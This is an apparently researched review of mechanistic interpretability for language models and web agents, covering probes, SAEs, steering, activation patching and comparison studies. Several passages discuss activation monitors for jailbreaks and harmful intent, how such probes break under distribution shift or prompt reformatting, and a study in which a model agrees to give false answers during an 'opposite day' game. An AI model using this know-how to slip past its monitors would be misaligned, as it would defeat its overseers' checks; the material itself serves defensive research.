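# Mechanistic Interpretability in Everyday Language Model Workflows

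## How language models and agents compute, and the tools for looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compare it to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code. The name originally distinguished the field from methods that explained a model using only its inputs and outputs. The field's scope is still unsettled. A strict definition covers only work that recovers the algorithm a network runs, while Rai and colleagues use a looser one that includes any work describing a model's internals. The looser definition is more useful to people who build things with language models, since some of the tools that need the least compute don't recover an algorithm.

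### From text to activations

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that take in text and predict what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, count four tokens for "Colosseum" in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model whose weights Meta has published. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that vector one layer at a time. A layer does two things. Its attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and its feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector that was already there:

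h_next = h + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. An activation, h for short, is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Because each component adds to the residual stream, an analyst can treat the final vector as a sum and work out what each component contributed. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases several methods on this property.

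After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software uses the probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next token.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the vector at the last token can draw on the whole prompt, which makes it the natural place to look. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. In that model, a prompt of 5,000 tokens produces 160,000 activations, or about 655 million numbers, before the model has written anything. Whoever runs the model can save them all, but it is hard to know what they mean.

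### A web agent at work

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that writes the prompt, calls the model, carries out the action the model wrote, collects the result and starts over. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions on one task.

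*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose task is to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. The agent runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. On each round, the harness gives the model the task, a simplified summary of the page, up to three of its previous steps and a list of available actions. Each action has a type (such as click or type), a selector (the string that locates an element in the page's code) and the element's visible text. The prompt tells the model, in capitals, to choose from the list. A good choice here would be to click the "Shop" link in the header, which opens the inventory. Instead, the model writes an instruction to type into a search box, an action that isn't on the list.

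Aghzal and colleagues call an action hallucinated when it is missing from the list. They examine activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and at the tokens where the selector field and its value begin. Reading activations earlier gives the harness more time to intervene, but later readings are taken closer to the action.

### Tools that only read

A linear probe takes one activation and returns a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that some property holds. Here the property would be "the coming action is not on the list":

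p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The weights w hold one number for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each pair and adds up the results, b shifts the total, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps it to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if activations had only three numbers, with h = (0.9, −0.2, 0.4), w = (1.5, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.75, the total would be 1.35 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.75 = 1, and p would be about 0.73. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

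To find w and b, an engineer runs the agent on many pages, saves h at the chosen token, and labels each action valid or invented by checking it against the list. The engineer then fits w and b to best separate the two groups, leaving the language model unchanged. Aghzal and colleagues collected 300 episodes and fitted a separate probe for each of the model's 28 layers at each of the three moments. They split the data by episode, so no episode supplied both training and test steps. Otherwise, a probe can score well by learning the quirks of one website.

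A high p at the CarMax step would mean that this activation resembles those that came before invented actions. The engineer could not tell from p why they are similar or whether the model uses the property, because a probe shows only that the information can be read from h. A probe can also fail on cases unlike its examples. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with cats, which may lie in different directions when they appear in biology, as pets or as a metaphor, so a probe fitted on some of these contexts can miss the others. A difference between the data used to develop a method and the data it is later applied to is called a distribution shift. Examples include a website that was not in the probe's data and a new way of formatting the action list.

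The logit lens needs no examples and no fitting. It takes an activation from the middle of the network and applies the model's last step to it early, after the usual normalisation:

p = softmax(h·W_U)

The logit lens ranks the vocabulary by roughly what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. At the token where the selector's value begins, it would show the engineer the leading candidates at each layer. If "Search" rose to the top on a page whose list has no search box, that would only hint that a generic notion of shopping sites was outweighing the actual list. A token that leads at layer 10 may be gone by the end, as Lincroft and colleagues warn, and information that matters later may never appear as a leading token. The lens also assumes that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. This is false in some models, especially in the early layers, so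 a refinement called the tuned lens first learns a correction for each layer.

Single numbers inside an activation seldom have a meaning of their own. Networks represent more concepts than they have numbers, which they can do by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this packing. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list a, with one entry for each item in a dictionary, and its decoder rebuilds h from that list:

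a = f(h·W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = a·W_dec + b_dec

Here W_enc, W_dec and the two b's are numbers that the SAE learns, and f is a simple function that may, for instance, replace negative numbers with zero. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first part grows as the rebuilt activation gets further from the original. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in a, so it grows when the encoder uses many of them. λ sets how heavily the second part is weighted against the first. If λ is zero, nothing pushes the list towards a few strong entries, but if it is too large, the reconstruction becomes less accurate. The dictionary is usually 16 to 128 times as long as h. The SAE that Aghzal and colleagues applied has 131,072 entries and is a variant that directly limits the number of active entries, in this case to 64 per token.

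Each row of W_dec is a feature, a direction that ideally stands for one concept. People, or another language model, name a feature from the texts that activate it or the tokens it makes more likely. For the CarMax step, the engineer would get a short list of feature names and their strengths, with hypothetical names such as "site search" and "car models". Unlike a probe, which finds only what somebody thought to label, an SAE might reveal something nobody had looked for. But SAEs mostly learn from ordinary text, where the concepts that matter to an agent may be rare, and the explanation omits whatever the reconstruction loses. Natural language autoencoders, a newer related method, use text instead of a dictionary. One model turns the activation into text, and another turns the text back into the activation.

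### Tools that intervene

Reading an activation can suggest that some direction matters. Changing the activation while the model runs is a way to test the suggestion, and the simplest change is steering, which adds a chosen vector v with strength α:

h′ = h + αv

The usual way to compute v is to average the activations from prompts that show a behaviour and subtract the average from prompts that show its opposite. An SAE feature or a probe's weights can also serve as v. Aghzal and colleagues used a probe's weights, dividing each by the spread of the corresponding number in the training data. They then flipped the sign so that the vector pointed towards "valid", scaled it to length 1 and tried strengths from 10 to 80.

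In the toy example above, w has a length of about 1.87, so a push of strength 1 directly against it lowers the total from 1 to −0.87 and the probe's p from 0.73 to 0.30. That drop follows from the arithmetic and would happen even if the direction had no influence on the agent. Evidence of influence comes from the actions the model writes after the push, measured by how many invented actions become valid and how many valid ones become invalid.

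Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use two prompts, "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, runs it on the Colosseum prompt for comparison, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one saved activation substituted in. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating this across layers and tokens shows which ones carry this information.

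The map covers only that difference. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would show where the model stores the language, but nothing about landmarks. For the CarMax step, an engineer might change only one line of the action list, such as the "Shop" entry, and trace which activations carry the change to the point where the model writes its selector.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on that activation. Heimersheim and Nanda use a thought experiment to show that the two tests can disagree. If the model needs components A and B together, restoring A alone does not recover the behaviour, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring A alone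 recovers the behaviour, but corrupting A alone has no visible effect.

A circuit is a small set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Rai and colleagues describe a circuit that continues repeated text using two attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer. Suppose a passage mentions the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". One head adds to the vector at "urs" the information that "D" came just before. When "D" appears again, the other head uses this information to raise the probability of "urs". To check a proposed circuit, researchers disable or replace everything outside it and see whether the behaviour remains. A similar mechanism seems suited to copying a selector out of an action list, and an engineer who had the circuit could try to find where the copying failed. Zhang and colleagues rate patching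 and circuit analysis as giving the strongest evidence about causes but needing the most resources, while probes and the logit lens need fewer resources and give weaker evidence.

### Four uses and their yardsticks

The engineer in charge of the CarMax agent might want to detect a problem in the current step or in last week's logs. Probes suit this because they score every step. A harder job is deciding whether to let an action through, since the harness has to click, hold back, ask the model again or call a person, and each mistake has consequences. To change the agent's behaviour, the engineer could steer the model or edit its weights so that the agent chooses "Shop". To explain the failure, the engineer has to find out why the agent came up with a search box, which shows whether to repair the prompt, the page summary or the model. Patching, circuits, features and the logit lens can help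 with this. A method that serves one of these purposes well can be useless for another. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between insights that alter a model's output and insights that guide decisions about deploying and using it.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows why detecting bad cases differs from deciding when to raise an alarm. To decide, an operator needs a threshold, the score above which the alarm goes off. Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor catches at that threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose that 10 actions in 1,000 are bad. A monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate catches 8 of them and flags about 50 harmless ones, so about six in seven alarms are false.

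AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, and computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose, two monitors with the same AUC can have very different recall at a false-positive rate of 5%.

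For agents, the false alarm rate per task also differs from the rate per step. The web agent in the CarMax example takes up to ten steps. If each harmless step has an independent 5% chance of setting off an alarm, a harmless ten-step task has a 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%, chance of setting off at least one. That chance is lower if the alarms tend to fall on the same tasks, but it is always between 5% and 50%, however the alarms are related.

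Setting the threshold also takes data. An operator might place it at the highest score among a set of harmless tasks. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of new harmless tasks will exceed it, the operator needs at least 59 independent tasks, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. With fewer tasks, no threshold can provide that guarantee, however good the probe is.

### Black box and white box

Whoever runs a language model can see its activations, but customers who send prompts to a hosted model cannot unless the provider shares them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as being able to choose inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations and the ability to retrain the model. Grey-box access lies between the two and may include, for example, the probabilities of output tokens. Likewise, a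 black-box monitor watches a model's text and actions, and a white-box monitor also reads its activations. Many users of commercial models therefore cannot run a white-box monitor.

A black-box monitor would be enough to catch the invented search box, because the harness has the list of valid actions and a line or two of code can check the model's answer against it. Activations could help catch an error before the model writes the action, or when the list can't reveal the error, such as when the agent clicks a button that exists but is the wrong one.

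White-box monitors also have a limit in principle, for which Gao gives a short proof. An activation is a fixed function of the text the model has read, so it can't contain information about the outcome that the text lacks. An ideal monitor with the whole text and unlimited computing power would therefore gain nothing from the activations. Actual monitors are far from ideal, and some see less of the text than the model does. A white-box monitor can still be useful if a small classifier detects something in the activations that a text-based monitor would miss, or would need more data or computation to find. Testing this requires comparing the two monitors directly on the same cases.

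## Controlled comparisons with simpler methods

Few studies compared interpretability methods with simpler ones before 2025. Researchers who proposed an interpretability method usually showed cases where it worked, and seldom tested a plain prompt or an ordinary classifier on the same cases. Between January and April 2025, researchers published five such comparisons. Most of the unfavorable results concerned SAEs, which had received a great deal of the field's effort.

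### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) covers both steering and detection. It uses 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two open Google models, the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE features with machine-written descriptions, so each one had an SAE feature that supposedly matched it. This should have favoured the SAEs.

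For each concept, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote answers that worked the concept in, and Gemma wrote ordinary answers without it. The researchers fitted each method on 144 such examples and tested detection on about 72 others, some of them traps in which a related word appears in a different sense. To test steering, they had Gemma answer everyday requests while a method pushed it towards the concept. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: how well it included the concept (c), how well it dealt with the request (i) and how fluent it was (f). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

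score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

For ratings of 2, 1 and 1, the denominator is 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 and the score is 1.2, a little under the ordinary mean of 1.33. The difference between the two means is largest when one rating is very low. An answer rated 2, 2 and 0 also has an ordinary mean of 1.33, but its harmonic mean is 0, so a method gets no credit for an answer if it steers so strongly that the text becomes gibberish. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on half of the requests and reported the score on the other half.

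The table gives averages over two layers of each model. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning (training a model further on new examples) by adjusting only a small set of added weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which fits a single direction for detection and steering at once. For detection, prompting means asking a language model whether a text contains the concept. For steering, it means putting an instruction to include the concept before the request.

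| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, picked by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, picked with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting steered the models best, and its lead was wider on the larger one. On the smaller Gemma 2 model, ReFT-r1 came close at one layer, scoring 0.633 against 0.698 for prompting. On the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 at one layer and 0.40 at the other. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and current models follow instructions much better, so prompting is probably harder to beat now.

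The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept and nearly the worst for producing it. An engineer whose probe detects invented actions therefore can't assume that steering the model against the probe's weights will prevent them. Steering harder doesn't solve this either, because with every method the model handled the requests less well as the strength increased.

SAE features did badly at detection when the researchers chose them by their published descriptions, many of which were evidently poor. They did much better (0.917) when the researchers used the labelled examples to find the feature that best separated the two classes. But counting words detected about as well, and the features chosen with labelled examples steered no better than those chosen by description.

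*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) is a partial rebuttal that starts from the problem of bad descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They checked which SAE features were active on posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", kept the best matches and then steered the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 by fixing those features at high values. Features found using posts from several of the sites steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, scoring roughly 0.6, but prompting still did better. They also re-ran 100 random features with the features' Neuronpedia descriptions and got scores much like the original ones, so AxBench's measurement seems sound for the features it used.

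The rebuttal's effect is less clear than its title suggests. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA figure from AxBench, which used different concepts, and did not train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting did better on those tags than on AxBench's concepts, which suggests that the tags are easier and that LoRA might have done better on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also present choosing a separate steering strength for each feature as a departure from AxBench, although Wu and colleagues report choosing one for each concept. The results still support the narrower finding that labelled data can locate SAE features that influence the output. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering with these features in production. They describe it as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking what a feature means.

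### Detecting a known property

AxBench tested detection on text that a model had generated for the benchmark. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, February 2025) tested SAEs more broadly, on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. The researchers read the activation at the last token, mainly in Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

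Each SAE probe was a linear classifier fitted to the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression, which is the ordinary linear probe, and four other standard classifiers, including a small neural network, all fitted to the raw activations.

With this many methods and datasets, an SAE probe is bound to do best somewhere by chance. To account for this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each dataset as an engineer might, by taking the one with the best validation AUC, and then recorded its AUC on held-out test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

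SAEs might still help when the data are poor, since a classifier that can use only a few meaningful features has less room to fit noise. To test this, the researchers cut the training data to as few as 2 examples, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the data, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions.

Researchers at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE classifiers in 2024, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to find out why. The Anthropic classifier used each feature's highest value in the text, while the one Kantamneni and colleagues had built used only the last token. When they adopted the Anthropic approach on 60 of the datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then added a stronger baseline, an attention-pooled probe, which works on raw activations and learns which tokens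 to weight most. The SAE share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the wins had depended on a weak baseline. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a LessWrong post, they recall that promising SAE results misled them at first, and that the gains disappeared whenever they worked hard on the baseline.

In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team describe training probes to detect prompts from users who want help with something harmful. They used 4,046 prompts for training. The harmful ones included jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get round a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count. The team then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

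A linear probe on one layer of Gemma 2 9B reached an AUC of 0.999 on new prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, and they worked on familiar prompts but did worse than the linear probe on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

This is partly because the SAE discards information. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Its AUC was lower than that of a probe on the original activations by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on the new ones, so a loss that is barely visible in an ordinary test can matter when the data change. Because of this and similar findings elsewhere, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. The comparison doesn't include a classifier that reads only the text, so it doesn't show whether this task needs activations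 at all.

Tillman and Mossing (2025) made that missing comparison in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, an OpenAI study from April 2025. They used a snapshot of ChatGPT-4o and tested four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, detecting the model's own wrong answers to factual questions, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. For their baseline, which needs no training examples, they showed the model the text, asked a yes-or-no question such as whether it contains violence, and compared the scores of the tokens "Yes" and "No". They compared this with linear probes, SAE probes and a hybrid called prompted probing, which asks the same question but fits a linear probe to the activation at the last token instead of using the model's answer.

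Asking the model directly was a strong baseline for harassment and violence, but any of the probes could beat it with enough labelled examples. On wrong factual answers, all of them beat it by a wide margin. The factual result came from selected cases, since Tillman and Mossing kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. Prompted probing needed the fewest examples. It requires an extra pass through the model, but when the question comes after the text, an operator can process the text once and add a short question for each of ten categories.

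Tillman and Mossing found better results for SAEs than the two earlier studies did. With plenty of data, SAE probes roughly matched prompted probes and beat ordinary last-token probes on most of the tasks. But Tillman and Mossing, like Anthropic, used each feature's highest value over the whole text, and they did not test an attention-pooled probe, which had removed most of the SAE advantage in the February study. The three studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

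They did not test fine-tuning a separate classifier, which is often the normal choice when labels exist, but they mention that a much smaller fine-tuned model matched or slightly beat their best methods at moderation. They gave the model no time to reason before it answered, and they warn that this probably understates how well asking the model can work. Reasoning models have improved a great deal since April 2025, so an engineer would have to repeat this part of the comparison before relying on it.

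### Finding the parts responsible

Detection doesn't reveal how a model arrives at its answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, April 2025) is a benchmark for methods that look for the components responsible for the answer. Prompting can't serve as a baseline here, because a model's text doesn't reveal which of its attention heads mattered, so the benchmark compares the methods only with one another and with random choices.

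The main tasks, all small and well defined, are completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million weights, to Llama 3.1 8B.

Half of the benchmark scores circuits. Suppose m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer that would be right for a slightly altered prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit is then

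f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the value when the experimenter has replaced every component's activation. If the whole model scores 5, nothing scores 1 and the circuit scores 4, then f is 0.75. A large enough circuit always gets close to 1, so Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and average the distance from 1. The best possible result is 0. Random circuits score around 0.7.

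Testing each connection separately by activation patching takes one run of the model per connection, which is impractical for larger models. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once from the model's gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust weights. The version that did best overall scored 0.03 (lower is better) on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, and 0.22 on the harder science questions in Llama, where random circuits scored 0.74. Activation patching, though exact, sometimes did worse than the estimate. On the Mary and John task in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, it scored 0.49 and attribution patching scored 0.02, perhaps because activation patching's long running time forced the researchers to use fewer examples.

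The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the carried one when adding 17 and 25. Adding 30 and 47 involves no carrying, so if a method has found where the model stores the carry, copying that part of the activation from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer. Distributed alignment search, which uses these predictions to fit its directions, did best. It succeeded 76% of the time in Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers, when the target was the position of the right answer in the easier science questions. Selecting individual numbers from the raw activation scored 63%, and selecting SAE features scored 54%. No method found convincing evidence of a stored carry in either of the two models tested, and the models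 may not add that way.

Researchers soon improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (November 2025) reports on an open competition built on MIB. Combining several methods produced better circuits, as did discarding components with unstable effects. Allowing non-linear transformations of the activations substantially improved results in the search for single quantities.

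For someone debugging an agent, the choice of cases matters more than the rankings. When Mueller and colleagues look for single quantities, they drop every example the model gets wrong and supply the algorithm the model might be following. An engineer with a failed CarMax task starts from a wrong answer and has no algorithm to check.

### When the data change

A monitor is trained once but has to work on data that keep changing. DeepMind's linear probe still worked on new jailbreaks, while its SAE probes held up less well. Kantamneni and colleagues saw the same pattern on eight datasets that they altered or replaced with harder versions. In one case, a feature that responded to the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on the same sentences translated into French, because it hardly responded to the phrase in any language but English. Tillman and Mossing trained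 probes on English passages or on conversations and tested them on the rest. SAE probes generalised worse than plain probes in two of four cases, while prompted probes never generalised worse than plain probes.

A conversation can also shift the representations that a probe measures. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (January 2026) reported fitting a linear probe for factuality in Gemma 3 27B. They used general yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", paired each with both answers and took the activation at the answer token. For each question they subtracted the probe's raw score for the false answer from its score for the true one, then summed the differences. A true answer scoring 2 and a false one scoring −1 contribute 3. If the scores swap places,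 they contribute −3.

Lampinen and colleagues first tested the probe on conversations in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the model agrees to give wrong answers. After a few such exchanges, the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe might have learned which answers the model was supposed to give instead of which were true, so they refitted it with opposite-day examples in the training data. This forced it to find a direction that did not depend on the game.

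Then they replayed longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. General science questions kept roughly the same scores, but scores for questions about the conversation's subject flipped. The effect was similar whether Gemma had written its side of the conversation or the researchers had pasted in another model's words, but it was much weaker for a science-fiction story clearly framed as fiction. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

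Lampinen and colleagues chose these conversations to be dramatic, and their results don't show that ordinary work, such as a long coding session, moves directions this way. The stability of the general questions is also encouraging for many probes. But the results show that a successful test on short, isolated prompts isn't enough. A probe for an agent needs testing late in long trajectories, on questions about the subject of the conversation, where the flips occurred.

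*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (March 2026) offers a more general reason why probes break when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. If a model represents no more concepts than there are numbers in an activation, a linear probe can still read a property that depends linearly on those concepts. If the model represents more concepts than that, the probe is no longer guaranteed to work.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and three concepts point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). An engineer who has seen the concepts only one at a time could build a probe for the first that subtracts the second number from the first and flags anything above 0.5, since the three concepts score 1, −1 and 0.2. When the first two concepts appear together, the activation is (1, 1), the score is 0 and the probe misses the first concept. A different straight boundary would fix that case, but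 if the concepts can also vary in strength, no straight boundary gets every case right.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports that SAEs also fail on such combinations, although they are meant to separate overlapping directions. An SAE's encoder estimates which dictionary entries are active in a single pass. Sparse coding, an older technique, instead searches for the few entries that best reconstruct each activation, and it recovered the underlying concepts where the SAE did not. However, it requires a good dictionary, and the search takes more computation than a single pass. Agents encounter new combinations all the time because each website combines familiar elements differently.

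### Looking for something nobody has labelled

In all of these tests, researchers choose a concept in advance, collect examples and count how often each method finds it. This can settle which method to use for a task that someone can describe, but it leaves out discovery, the use for which SAEs seemed most promising.

While preparing the harmful prompts for its detection study, the DeepMind team happened to notice that one of the best SAE features for separating them from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and several other formatting quirks before fitting any probes, and thinks it might never have noticed the problem if it had used only linear probes. The corrections also helped the linear probe, which outperformed the SAE, so the SAE contributed to the probe's score.

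Kantamneni and colleagues also noticed that one SAE feature often conflicted with incorrect labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the majority rejected 25% of the labels. Logistic regression could identify the mislabelled sentences too, although the SAE feature did better on them. In a dataset of human and AI writing, another feature helped the researchers notice that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They found the same pattern by running the logistic regression classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. But they ran both baseline checks after they had already learned from an SAE what to look for, so a search without that hint would have been a fairer comparison.

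Soon after the DeepMind post appeared, interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued online that such probing tests provide little evidence about SAEs. He thought even a perfect SAE might not yield probes that generalise better than ordinary ones, because the tests also assume that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He also considered a linear probe a non-interpretability baseline unless someone uses the direction it finds. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that the size of the gap suggested a failure to find the right concepts. The team member agreed that discovery remained promising and that the team had not tested it.

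Nobody has a true list of the concepts in a real model, so it is hard to check whether an SAE's dictionary contains the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) avoids this problem by testing SAEs on artificial data made from known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An engineer who judges an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations could therefore have a dictionary that is missing most of the important features. SAEs may do better on real activations than on this artificial data.

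Marks roughly estimates that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems that nobody anticipated. He sees most of the value in cases where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolate it. His example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and has come to rely on gender. A person can look through its SAE features, recognise those that represent gender and switch them off, without any examples labelled by gender. Ordinary classifiers need such labels, so they start at a disadvantage on this task. However, someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, which made him less confident that the method would work on a harder one, but he still thinks interpretability could solve this kind of problem where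 almost nothing else could.

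## Experiments on agents that use tools and browse the web

Most of the comparisons so far used short, self-contained texts. An agent's input is longer, and each action the agent takes changes it. Nearly all experiments on such inputs date from 2026, and most used open models that are small by current standards.

### Inventing page elements

The agent that looked for a search box on CarMax is from the most detailed of these experiments, by Aghzal and colleagues. It ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and worked on live websites, with tasks from the public collection Online-Mind2Web. Over 300 episodes it took 2,071 actions, 32.6% of which were not on the list in the prompt.

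The logit lens gave a first hint about these steps. When the model invented an element, the leading words in layers 21 to 27 were usually "Search", "Enter", "Find" or "Explore", and at layer 24 the leading word was often the Chinese for "search". When the action was valid, the leading words in those layers came from the page. When it invents an element, the model seems to form a generic plan without adapting it to the page.

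Aghzal and colleagues fitted probes on 1,433 actions and tested them on 356 from other episodes. At the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, the best probe (at layer 18) reached an AUC of 0.80. Probes at the start of the selector did better, even at the first layer. That layer has done little more than combine nearby words, so part of the signal at the selector probably comes from what the model has just written, such as "type" instead of "click". A classifier trained only on the text might pick up the same cue, but the study doesn't include one.

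Steering worked best at layer 17, the start of the selector. The table gives the share of invented actions that became valid ("fixed") and the share of valid actions that became invented ("broken"). The last two columns come from a second test that used the same tasks and vector but changed the action list from JSON to a numbered list.

| Steering strength | Fixed, JSON list | Broken, JSON list | Fixed, numbered list | Broken, numbered list |
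|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

Higher steering strengths gave worse results. At strength 60 the vector fixed 48.8% and broke 30.2%, and at 80 it fixed nothing and broke almost everything. Steering at the last token of the prompt, where an early warning would be most useful, never fixed more than 41.5%.

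The 85% figure is imprecise. The percentages are consistent with 35 fixes among 41 invented actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 93%. The figure is also the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, and choosing the best result tends to overestimate the true rate.

Steering every step fixes 85% of the agent's invented actions but breaks 7% of its valid ones, so whether it helps overall depends on how often the agent invents actions. Among 1,000 actions from this agent, 326 would be invented, and steering would fix about 278 of them and break about 47 valid ones. If the two rates stayed the same for an agent that invented only 5% of its actions, steering would fix about 43 and break about 67. At those rates, steering every step would fix more actions than it breaks only for agents that invent more than about 7.6%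 of their actions.

The score also counts an action as fixed whenever it appears on the list, so steering that replaced an action on the imaginary search box with a click on the privacy policy would count as a success. The obvious alternative to steering is a harness that checks the action against the list and asks the model again if it isn't there, or that makes the model answer with an item's number. Neither method needs access to activations, and Aghzal and colleagues did not compare steering with them.

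The drop from 85.4% to 58.1% came after reformatting alone, with the same websites and tasks, and the probe's AUC also fell substantially. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects the format of the list as well as the agent's mistake. An engineer who tidied up a prompt could therefore weaken a safeguard without changing the safeguard's code. Fitting the probe on several formats might help, as refitting on opposite-day examples did for Lampinen and colleagues, but that is untested here.

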